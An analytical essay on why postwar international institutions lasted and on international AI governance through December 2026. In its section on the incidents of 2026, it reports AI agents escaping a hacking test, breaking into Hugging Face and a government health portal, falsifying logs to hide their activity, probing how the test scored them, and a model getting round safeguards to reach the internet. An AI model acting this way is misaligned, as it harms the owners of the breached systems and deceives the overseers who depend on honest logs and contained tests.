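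Of the postwar institutions, the civil aviation system is in the best condition. Airlines carry about five billion passengers a year under standards that the International Civil Aviation Organization keeps revising. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia kept several hundred aircraft that its airlines had leased from foreign companies and put them on its own register, although the 1944 Chicago Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once. The organisation published a safety warning about Russia in June 2022. Russia had no veto there, and that October it failed to win enough votes to keep its seat on the governing council.

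## Why some parts lasted and others did not

Eighty years is old for an international organisation. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had died. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within two decades.

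Her death rates for each decade give a benchmark for the bodies of the 1940s. About 18 per cent of the organisations in existence died in the 1950s, 16 per cent in the 1960s, 12 per cent in the 1970s, 5 per cent in the 1980s, 18 per cent in the 1990s and 8 per cent in the 2000s. An organisation that ran the average risk throughout would have survived all six decades with a probability of

$$0.823\times 0.843\times 0.880\times 0.949\times 0.823\times 0.924\approx 0.44.$$

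If the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the civil aviation organisation and NATO had each faced that risk independently, the chance of all five surviving would have been 0.44⁵, or less than 2 per cent. Either something protected these five, or they are on the list only because they survived.

An institution can also survive while doing little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) measured the activity of international economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52 per cent were functioning, 10 per cent were dead and 38 per cent were "zombies", which still existed but did little. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and act with some independence. In a later policy brief, Gray compares an organisation's meetings and other activities with its own past level. This detects when a body has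 become less active but can miss one that is busy and ineffective. The Security Council, for example, still passes dozens of resolutions a year but could do nothing about the war in Ukraine.

### A strong state that ties its own hands

The best-known explanation of the settlement's durability is self-binding. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) starts from the sudden gain in power that a great war gives its main winner. The winner can dominate the other states, withdraw and leave them to their own disputes, or build an order they will accept.

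The third course appeals to a winner that thinks ahead. Its lead may shrink, and forcing its way in every dispute takes a lot of resources, so it wants to fix favourable rules while it is strong. The weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so it accepts some limits on its power in return for their commitment to the rules. They must be able to believe that the limits will hold, and Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making such promises because the institutions that link them are harder to undo. The resulting order lasts because it "limits the returns to power", much as a constitution limits what a party can do after winning an election. On this account, a settlement should be stronger when the winner's lead is large and the main states involved are democracies.

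NATO fits this argument well, because Western European governments in 1949 feared that the Americans would leave, and the treaty gave them a reason to expect the Americans to stay. Ikenberry argues that Western institutions also help explain the quiet end of the Cold War. In his account, Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because these institutions made the West less likely to exploit their retreat.

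Atomic control fits Ikenberry's argument badly. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, about as large a lead as a state can have, and offered to give it up in stages. The size of that lead made agreement harder, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its atomic plants while the United States still had bombs. Ikenberry could attribute the failure to the Soviet Union not being a democracy, but the Soviet Union was also a founding member of the Security Council, which still exists.

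Critics can also point out that the United States bound itself very little. Ikenberry concedes that Washington tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible. It could veto any enforcement against itself in the Security Council and any amendment to the Fund's Articles. It also broke its promise to sell gold in 1971, when keeping it became too costly. The withdrawal of the steel tariffs in 2003 is better evidence of restraint, although the threat of European retaliation helped bring it about.

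Most of the world had no part in the bargain. Ikenberry's claim about durability covers relations among the industrial democracies. In his review of the book, the historian Alex Roland points out that Ikenberry describes two postwar orders. The Western one ran on rules, while the United States contained the communist bloc with traditional instruments of power. Many countries belonged to neither. Iran and Guatemala were founding members of the UN, and the United States helped overthrow their governments in 1953 and 1954. Self-binding may explain why Britain and Japan accepted American leadership, but India and Ghana needed other reasons to stay in the UN and the Fund, such as a vote in the Assembly and access to loans.

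*Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) reassesses the book's theory in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. China's rise poses a problem for the theory, which holds that the winner of a war builds institutions to insure itself against a shrinking lead. The United States should have come to value those institutions more as China grew, but it has instead attacked several of them. Elections pose another problem. They may make a democracy's policies easier for outsiders to follow, but they also let each new president repudiate the last one's promises.

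### American power

Robert Gilpin's explanation does not rely on the strongest state restraining itself. As Ikenberry summarises it, the strongest state writes the rules after a great war, and the rules reflect the distribution of power at that moment. Power then shifts while the rules stay the same, until the mismatch leads to another great war and new rules. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued more narrowly in *The World in Depression* (1973) that in a slump some country has to keep its market open to other countries' goods, keep lending abroad and supply cash in a panic. By 1929 Britain could no longer do this and the United States was not yet willing.

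Fixed exchange rates are the best evidence for both men's arguments. They depended on American gold, and they ended soon after the United States stopped selling it. Civil aviation is evidence against those arguments. In 1944 the United States owned most of the world's long-range transport aircraft. It lost that position long ago, but airlines everywhere still follow the common standards.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested the effect of power on a larger scale. They followed 150 organisations, chosen from a list of 534 to represent each region and policy field, from 1815 to 2014. Of these, 36 died outright, 16 gave way to a successor and 9 became part of another body. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much each feature multiplies an organisation's risk of dying in a given year. The distribution of power among members had no significant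 effect. But they measured power by soldiers, military spending, energy use, steel output and population, which are a poor guide to a country's ability to run the world's currency.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of its members that leave. But organisations tend to survive when a region's leading power leaves, and many of these powers later return, often after reforms. This matches the American record at UNESCO and the International Labour Organization. The organisations may survive because a government that expects to return has little reason to wreck the organisation as it leaves. The paper's data end in the mid-2010s, so they do not cover the present American withdrawals.

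### The cost of starting again

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can outlive the power that created them. Governments want to know what others are doing, who has broken a promise and where to take a complaint, and negotiating an institution that meets these needs can take years. Once they have one, they can add another subject to its work with little extra effort. They may therefore keep a mediocre institution because the benefits of a better one would take too long to outweigh the effort of creating it.

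Suppose the existing body is worth *b* a year to its members, an ideal replacement would be worth *b′*, and agreeing on the replacement would cost *C*. Over *T* years, starting again is worthwhile only if

$$(b'-b)\,T>C.$$

If the old body is worth 8 units a year, the new one would be worth 10, and the negotiations would cost 30, members would need fifteen years to break even, which is longer than most finance ministers stay in office.

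The Fund after 1973 is a good example. It had lost its main rule, but it still had money, economists and nearly every indebted government as a member, so governments did not have to create a new lender when Mexico ran out of dollars in 1982. Keohane's argument does not explain why the World Trade Organization lost its appeals body, which was cheap to run and which most members want back. Even if most members benefit from an institution, it cannot continue if one government is able to stop it.

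Governments also start again more often than Keohane's argument suggests. Successors replaced 61 of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 defunct organisations, which makes replacement the most common way for an organisation to end. But governments rarely start from nothing. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 major defunct organisations and found that legal arrangements or assets passed to another body in 21 cases. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, took over from the International Institute of Agriculture. Keohane's argument therefore holds better for an organisation's work than for the organisation itself.

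Another explanation is path dependence, in which an institution becomes harder to leave as people learn its rules and invest in them. This explains civil aviation well but fixed exchange rates poorly. Central banks had organised their work around fixed rates for a quarter of a century, yet the largest economies abandoned them in nineteen months.

The political scientist Paul Pierson wrote in 1996, in a passage that Debre and Dijkstra quote, that members of the European Union had more and more to lose by leaving, which had made exit "virtually unthinkable". Britain voted to leave twenty years later. The losses were as large as he had said, but British voters were willing to accept them.

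Celeste Wallander applied similar reasoning to NATO in 2000. The allies had built a joint command, common procedures and habits of planning together, and many of these had uses beyond fighting the Soviet Union, such as easing the allies' suspicions of one another. When the Soviet threat disappeared, adapting what they had was easier than building something else. But such assets preserve an organisation only if its members want to keep using them. The Warsaw Pact also had a joint command and common equipment, and its members dissolved it in 1991.

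Organisations seem to become safer with age, but the same pattern would appear even if none of them grew stronger, because the weaker ones tend to die sooner. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that the risk of death is highest in the first three decades and levels off at about fifty years, and eleven of the twenty-four organisations founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015. Suppose half of all organisations have a 5 per cent chance of dying each year and the other half a 1 per cent chance. The average risk starts at 3 per cent. After thirty years most of the weaker ones have gone, and the average risk among the rest is 1.9 per cent.

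### Escape clauses

Barbara Koremenos, who studies treaty design, argues that flexibility also helps treaties last. Governments cannot foresee how burdensome a promise will become. If the treaty lets them suspend a duty, change a rule or reconsider after a fixed number of years, they can deal with a shock without breaking the treaty. Under a rigid treaty, they must either comply, however heavy the burden, or abandon it.

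The tariff agreement of 1947 supports the view that flexibility helps agreements last. A government could withdraw a tariff concession for a time if a surge of imports was hurting its producers, and it could leave the agreement altogether at short notice, but hardly any left. The adjustable exchange-rate peg also allowed for changes, but it collapsed because other countries could devalue against the dollar while the United States had no comparable way to adjust. The UN Charter is harder to reconcile with this view, since it is one of the most rigid texts of the settlement and has lasted as long as any.

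Debre and Dijkstra looked for four kinds of flexibility in founding treaties: withdrawal clauses, loosely worded mandates, procedures for amendment or expiry, and majority voting. Their combined measure had no significant effect on survival. However, organisations that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first years and less likely to die after about ten. Because the coding covers only treaty clauses, it would miss the Security Council's practice of treating an abstention as consent, which has given the Charter some of the flexibility that its text lacks.

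Their strongest result was that organisations with more than fifty permanent employees had between a ninth and a quarter of the risk of death that smaller ones had, depending on the period covered and how disagreement among members was measured. Only four large organisations in the sample had died: the League of Nations, the commission that supervised the Rhineland after the First World War, the Soviet bloc's economic council (Comecon), and a bureau for computing policy that lost out to UNESCO. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, later looked for such cases and found 21 since 1815, still a lower rate than among minor organisations.

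Staff might help an organisation survive by finding compromises between members, taking on new work and lobbying for money, but the study's methods make this result more likely. The researchers had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. If the literature on an organisation gave no sign of a large secretariat, they recorded it as small, so some failed organisations may be in the small group because they left few records. They also added six prominent organisations to the random sample, including the UN, the Fund and NATO, and all six still existed in 2014.

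A large staff can also be a result of survival. The tariff agreement started with almost no employees and acquired a substantial secretariat as governments gave it more to do. Even if staff do protect an organisation, its members can cut them, as they did when they abolished 2,900 UN posts in January 2026. After Trump's first term, Debre and Dijkstra, in *Trump's 'America First' approach has targeted international institutions*, expected a brighter future for these organisations under President Biden. Trump's second term has tested them harder than his first term or Biden's did.

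### No third world war

All these explanations depend on the organisations having had time to become established, which they had because the great powers have not fought another general war since 1945. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 19 per cent of existing organisations died in the 1910s, 25 per cent in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s. Her later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, also finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death.

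The First World War shows which kinds of organisation a general war destroys. Of the forty-seven organisations that existed when it began, sixteen had ceased to exist by 1929.

| Type of organisation | In existence in 1914 | Dead by 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 19 | 2 |
| Social | 12 | 4 |
| Economic | 10 | 6 |
| Security | 2 | 2 |
| Courts and general bodies | 4 | 2 |

Nine of the twelve European organisations ceased to exist, compared with four of the twenty-five global ones. Those that lasted had fourteen members on average, and those that did not had seven.

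The long peace is probably the main reason the Security Council still exists. The League of Nations did not survive a war that three former members of its Council had started, and the Security Council has never faced a war on that scale. War does not explain why atomic control and the Havana Charter for trade failed, since there was no world war when negotiators gave up on them. Peace does not guarantee survival either, as 18 per cent of organisations died in the peaceful 1990s.

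Debre and Dijkstra found that war between members had no significant effect on whether an organisation survived. But they counted fighting between any two members, and in an organisation as large as the UN some pair is often fighting, so their finding is weak evidence about what would happen if the United States and China went to war. The institutions may also have helped to keep the peace, in which case peace is partly a result of their survival. But nuclear weapons and exhaustion after the war are simpler explanations for peace in the first decades, when the Security Council was mostly deadlocked.

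### Scoring the settlement

The next table scores eight parts of the settlement by how much of each survived in December 2026. A score of 2 means largely intact, 1 means partly intact, and 0 means gone or never established. The last two columns describe each part's design.

| Part | Law | Function | Norm | Can one state block decisions? | Ways around the rules, or out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes, any of five | Self-defence without permission; no exit clause |
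| Forces for the Council | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes, any of five | No duty until a state signs an agreement |
| Monetary Fund | 2 | 1 | 0 | Only major ones, by the United States | New exchange rate; exit at any time |
| World Bank | 2 | 2 | No rule to score | Only changes to its Articles, by the United States | Exit at any time |
| Trade rules of 1947 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, because members decide by consensus | Temporary tariffs; exit on short notice |
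| Civil aviation | 2 | 2 | 2 | No | A state may report that it does not follow a standard |
| Atomic control | 0 | 0 | 1 | No veto on punishment in the American plan | No exceptions |
| NATO | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes, because members decide by consensus | Each ally chooses its own response; exit on a year's notice |

Several of these scores are debatable. The Council's planned forces get a 1 for function because willing states have sometimes fought with its authorization, although no army has ever been under its command. Atomic control gets a 1 as a norm because nobody has used the bomb in war since 1945, but nine countries have it, which the plan was meant to prevent. NATO loses a point because its strongest member refused for a year to rule out taking land from another member by force.

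Voting rules alone do not distinguish the strong parts from the weak ones. Civil aviation, which has the highest scores, gives no state a veto over its standards, and the American plan for atomic control, which has the lowest, would have given no state a veto over punishment. Escape clauses may explain more of the difference, but not all of it. The atomic plan allowed no exceptions and failed completely, but the International Monetary Fund's exchange-rate rule disappeared even though the Fund had escape clauses.

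What an institution governs matters more. An airline gains little by ignoring common signals, even when nobody punishes it, but a state may gain a great deal by secretly building a nuclear bomb or seizing a neighbour's land. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures fit this pattern. Compared with economic organisations, technical ones have about half the risk of death and security ones about 1.8 times the risk, when she counts replaced and merged organisations as survivors.

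Broad membership may also help, because a global organisation still has work to do elsewhere when one region is in crisis. In her data, 28 per cent of global organisations have died, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones. She also reports that European organisations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, but that figure holds constant whether an organisation restricts its membership by geography. European organisations normally do, and her model associates that restriction with a much lower risk, which more than offsets the sevenfold increase. Successful organisations also attract members, so a long membership list is partly a result of having survived.

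### 1815, 1919 and 1991

After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed in 1815 to hold regular meetings, and in 1818 they admitted France. The congresses stopped after 1822 because Britain would not help put down revolutions abroad, but the powers kept consulting each other and did not fight one another until the Crimean War of the 1850s. Ikenberry regards this arrangement as the first attempt to restrain power through institutions. Roland finds that interpretation more illustrative than original, since historians had long described the same meetings as the Concert of Europe. The Concert had no staff or building. The settlement of 1815 also created a commission to keep the Rhine open to shipping, and that commission still operates in Strasbourg.

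The settlement of 1919 followed a similar course. The League failed, but the International Labour Organization, founded with it, survives as a UN agency, and the Chicago negotiators took much of their technical material from the air convention of the same year. Some of the least dramatic work of 1815, 1919 and 1945 has lasted best. Ikenberry's theory also explains part of the difference between 1919 and 1945. America's lead was smaller after the first war, and when the Senate rejected the treaty, America's allies were abandoned, as they had feared.

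In 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed without a general war, and no founding conference followed. Comecon and the Warsaw Pact dissolved that year, while Western institutions took in new members. Gilpin's theory explains the Soviet bodies well, since they disappeared almost as soon as Moscow could no longer hold them together. It explains NATO less well, because NATO lost its enemy and then expanded. Comecon and NATO both date from 1949, and each had a dominant member. But most of Comecon's European members had joined under Soviet occupation or pressure, and after 1991 many of them asked to join NATO. An institution's survival seems to have depended on its members' consent as well as on the power of its dominant state.

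The settlements differed in how far they included the defeated powers. France rejoined the great powers within three years of 1815, and West Germany joined NATO ten years after Hitler's defeat. After the First World War, the League of Nations did not admit Germany until 1926. Russia inherited the Soviet seat on the Security Council and joined the IMF in 1992, but it never joined NATO, which dominated European security. Germany after 1919 and Russia after 1991 both later attacked their neighbours. Four cases cannot show that exclusion was the cause, because both countries also came under leaders who wanted more territory, and Russia's seat on the Council did not restrain it.

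### Too few cases

Eight parts of one settlement are a small sample for testing six explanations. Three yes-or-no features, such as a veto, an escape clause and a large staff, allow eight combinations, so each part could have a different one and almost any explanation would fit. The parts are also not independent, because the same few governments founded them after the same war. Even the larger data sets depend on how researchers classify each case. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats the League as an organisation that the UN replaced, while Debre and Dijkstra count it as one that died.

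Studying near misses such as atomic control and the Havana Charter helps to correct for looking only at institutions that survived. But scholars who emphasise conditions before a juncture warn, as Capoccia reports, that the same shock can have different results because the cases already differed. Civil aviation was a familiar subject with a commission dating from 1919 and decades of technical work, whereas atomic control began from nothing six months after Hiroshima. Some of the success that seems due to good design in aviation may therefore be due to this head start.

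A feature that keeps an organisation alive can also make it work less well. The League lost Japan, Germany and Italy in the 1930s. No permanent member of the Security Council has left the UN, and one likely reason is that each can veto action against itself. Russia has used that veto to stop the Council from acting over Ukraine, and any permanent member can block an amendment to remove it. The American veto in the IMF made membership acceptable to Congress, but it now slows any shift of votes towards China. The WTO's consensus rule assured smaller countries that large ones could not outvote them, but since 2017 the United States has used it to block every new appeals judge.

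## International AI governance from 2023 to December 2026

Since 2023, governments and companies have agreed on many principles for artificial intelligence but very few binding rules. Most of the agreements they have signed are voluntary, so a signatory can ignore them without breaking any legal duty.

| Arrangement | Date | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None |
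| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | None |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | EU members, and companies that sell there | Binding, with fines |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened September 2024 | Any state that ratifies | Binding on those states |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | UN members | None |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Six American companies | None |
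| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Two governments | None |

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that a hundred countries belonged to none.

### Four summits

The first AI summit met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models. In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own level and judges whether a model has reached it.

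The mood changed at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Chesterman writes that many attendees described it as closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, and both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes that year. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits.

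### The rules that bind

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires countries that ratify it to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. Countries outside Europe may join, and the Biden administration signed the treaty in September 2024, but a country does not have to carry it out until it ratifies.

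The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each member may apply the convention's rules or choose different measures. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and members may exempt national security. It therefore largely does not cover a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in its own laboratory.

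The European Union's AI Act has stronger enforcement. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. American companies have to comply if they want European customers. But the Act exempts military systems and cannot stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

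### What the UN bodies may do

In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. Chesterman, who had been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, says there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. The Assembly set up the panel and the meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025.

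The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent governments. No more than two may come from the same country. The secretary-general nominates them and the General Assembly appoints them, so no permanent member of the Security Council can veto a nominee. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first forty by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel reviews existing research and reports once a year, without telling governments what to do. It covers only non-military AI and has no right to inspect laboratories or demand data from companies.

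The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to exchange views, but cannot adopt rules. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the panel released a preliminary report there, with evidence of human-rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a network for sharing skills, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on the environmental effects of AI.

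Hickok and colleagues call the UN a leading force in AI governance. They are not neutral judges, because their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed an international panel in 2023. The UN has been active, but none of the bodies it has created can require anything of the companies that build the most capable models. Guterres's initiatives also depend on a successor whom the Security Council has yet to choose, and on an organisation short of money.

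Governments are addressing military AI separately. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions stating that international law applies to it. Government experts are discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons that could not be used in compliance with the laws of war, but they have not agreed on one.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of these agents, which carry out computer tasks with little human help, and had meant to keep them isolated. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them.

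Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal. In September an OpenAI model under development got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, a step it said had cost it ground against competitors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

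On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One of his reasons was that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, agreed within hours. Both briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can each veto any binding Council measure.

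### Promises from the companies

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. Two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

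Several laboratories asked for more regulation on 30 November. Amodei published a second essay with proposals for Congress. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The government could block a release or stop development.

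Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people have less and less time to check the results.

Anthropic adopted a weaker version itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks that even two weeks would help to break the loop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of models to get from the start of full self-improvement to a critical level of capability. On that assumption, the 14-day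 wait would add

$$6\times 14=84\ \text{days},$$

compared with 360 to 540 days under the law Amodei proposes. Häggström is right that 84 days is very little time. Anthropic would also be the only company waiting, so the gain could be smaller still if competitors went ahead.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up part of the lost time. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

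Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argued that an AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned with human values. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before its models could pass the next limit. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need an agreed way to measure how much more intelligent a machine is than a person, and no such measure exists.

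Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal. Amodei's list is specific enough to be an exception, and it would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors.

### Washington and Beijing

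In September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, held their governments' first dialogue on AI under this arrangement as part of trade talks in New York, CCTV News reported. The presidents then made the arrangement official during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to hold another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new name. Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

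The channel could help prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agents accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. InfoCom noted that the White House text did not give a starting date, define an incident or specify what information the governments would share.

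Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser who spoke to VOA, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. The 1963 hotline needed no such preparation, because it connected two governments that controlled their own missiles. Private companies run most of the systems an AI channel would have to cover, so a government may be unable to warn its rival of an accident unless the company reports it.

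Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar questions in mind. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested in a commentary that the November round of US-China AI talks should work towards common grades of risk (华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

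People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the channel was still not working shortly before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that officials were relying on direct contacts, To Thema Online reported. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

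Nobody has explained what human involvement means. It could mean that a general approves a whole campaign and a machine chooses the targets, or that a commander must confirm every strike. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden had made a narrower and clearer promise that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the formal dialogue would take place on the 27th, apparently of November, but it is unclear whether it did. The clearest result of that month's talks is therefore an unwritten understanding that Bessent described. The dialogue also depends on good relations in other fields, since it takes place through trade talks and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that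 relations between the two countries allow.

### The case against brakes

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He calls the technology "almost completely good" and says restrictions would destroy its potential, though he concedes it needs watching. His administration also wants to stay ahead of China. On 16 November it tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

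That lead can also make talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more room to approve discussions with Beijing, though Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. McGuire points out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. Assessments and audits are fixed costs. A company with one large family of models can spread them over billions of dollars in sales, but a small company that adapts many models for individual customers cannot. The objection has some merit, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only eleven days before Amodei's essay. A law could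 address much of the objection by exempting models below a certain level of capability, though safety campaigners reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. Self-interest also does not fully explain the companies' conduct, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training at their own expense.

China's government also rejects a slowdown. In September its foreign ministry warned against "spreading panic", Guancha reported. At a forum in Hong Kong after the essays of 30 November, several Chinese experts argued against a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a government adviser, said development came first and restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese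 institute on AI strategy, wanted scientific evidence and market conditions to set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake.

Gong's demand for evidence is reasonable, and the public evidence so far is mixed. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can leave a test and attack real computers, but not that people will soon be unable to stop them. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, but the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. These employees know the models better than outsiders, who cannot check their judgement.

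The Chinese experts acknowledged the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun. Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. Amodei wants American law to require such reporting too, and Triolo thinks the channel between Washington and Beijing cannot work without it. American legislation has become more likely since the Democrats' large gains in November's midterm elections, according to The Business Times, although Trump could still veto it.

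## Whether a window like 1945 could open for AI

The founders of the postwar institutions had several advantages at once. A world war had discredited the League of Nations, and a few governments held most of the power. Those governments were still allies, their officials had drafts ready, and their legislators were willing to approve the final agreements. Apart from the atomic bomb, the things they wanted to regulate changed slowly. As of December 2026, only some of these conditions hold for AI.

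### What AI has and lacks

The outbreak of war in 1939 discredited the League of Nations, whose main job had been to prevent such a war. AI has no single body to discredit. The closest equivalent is the companies' promise to police themselves, which lost credibility in the summer of 2026 when AI agents escaped from tests and broke into real computers. But those break-ins killed nobody, and the main response in Washington was another set of voluntary promises. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them argue that the two cases differ fundamentally because governments recognised the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but do not yet agree about the risks of AI. This difference is easy to overrate, since agreeing that the bomb was terrible did not help Washington and Moscow agree on what to do about it.

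Power over AI is concentrated, as power was in 1945. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest developers. For many steps in making advanced chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, whereas each of the goods under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the American lead in AI is smaller than its nuclear lead was in 1945, when it had the bomb four years before any other country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped AI development, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

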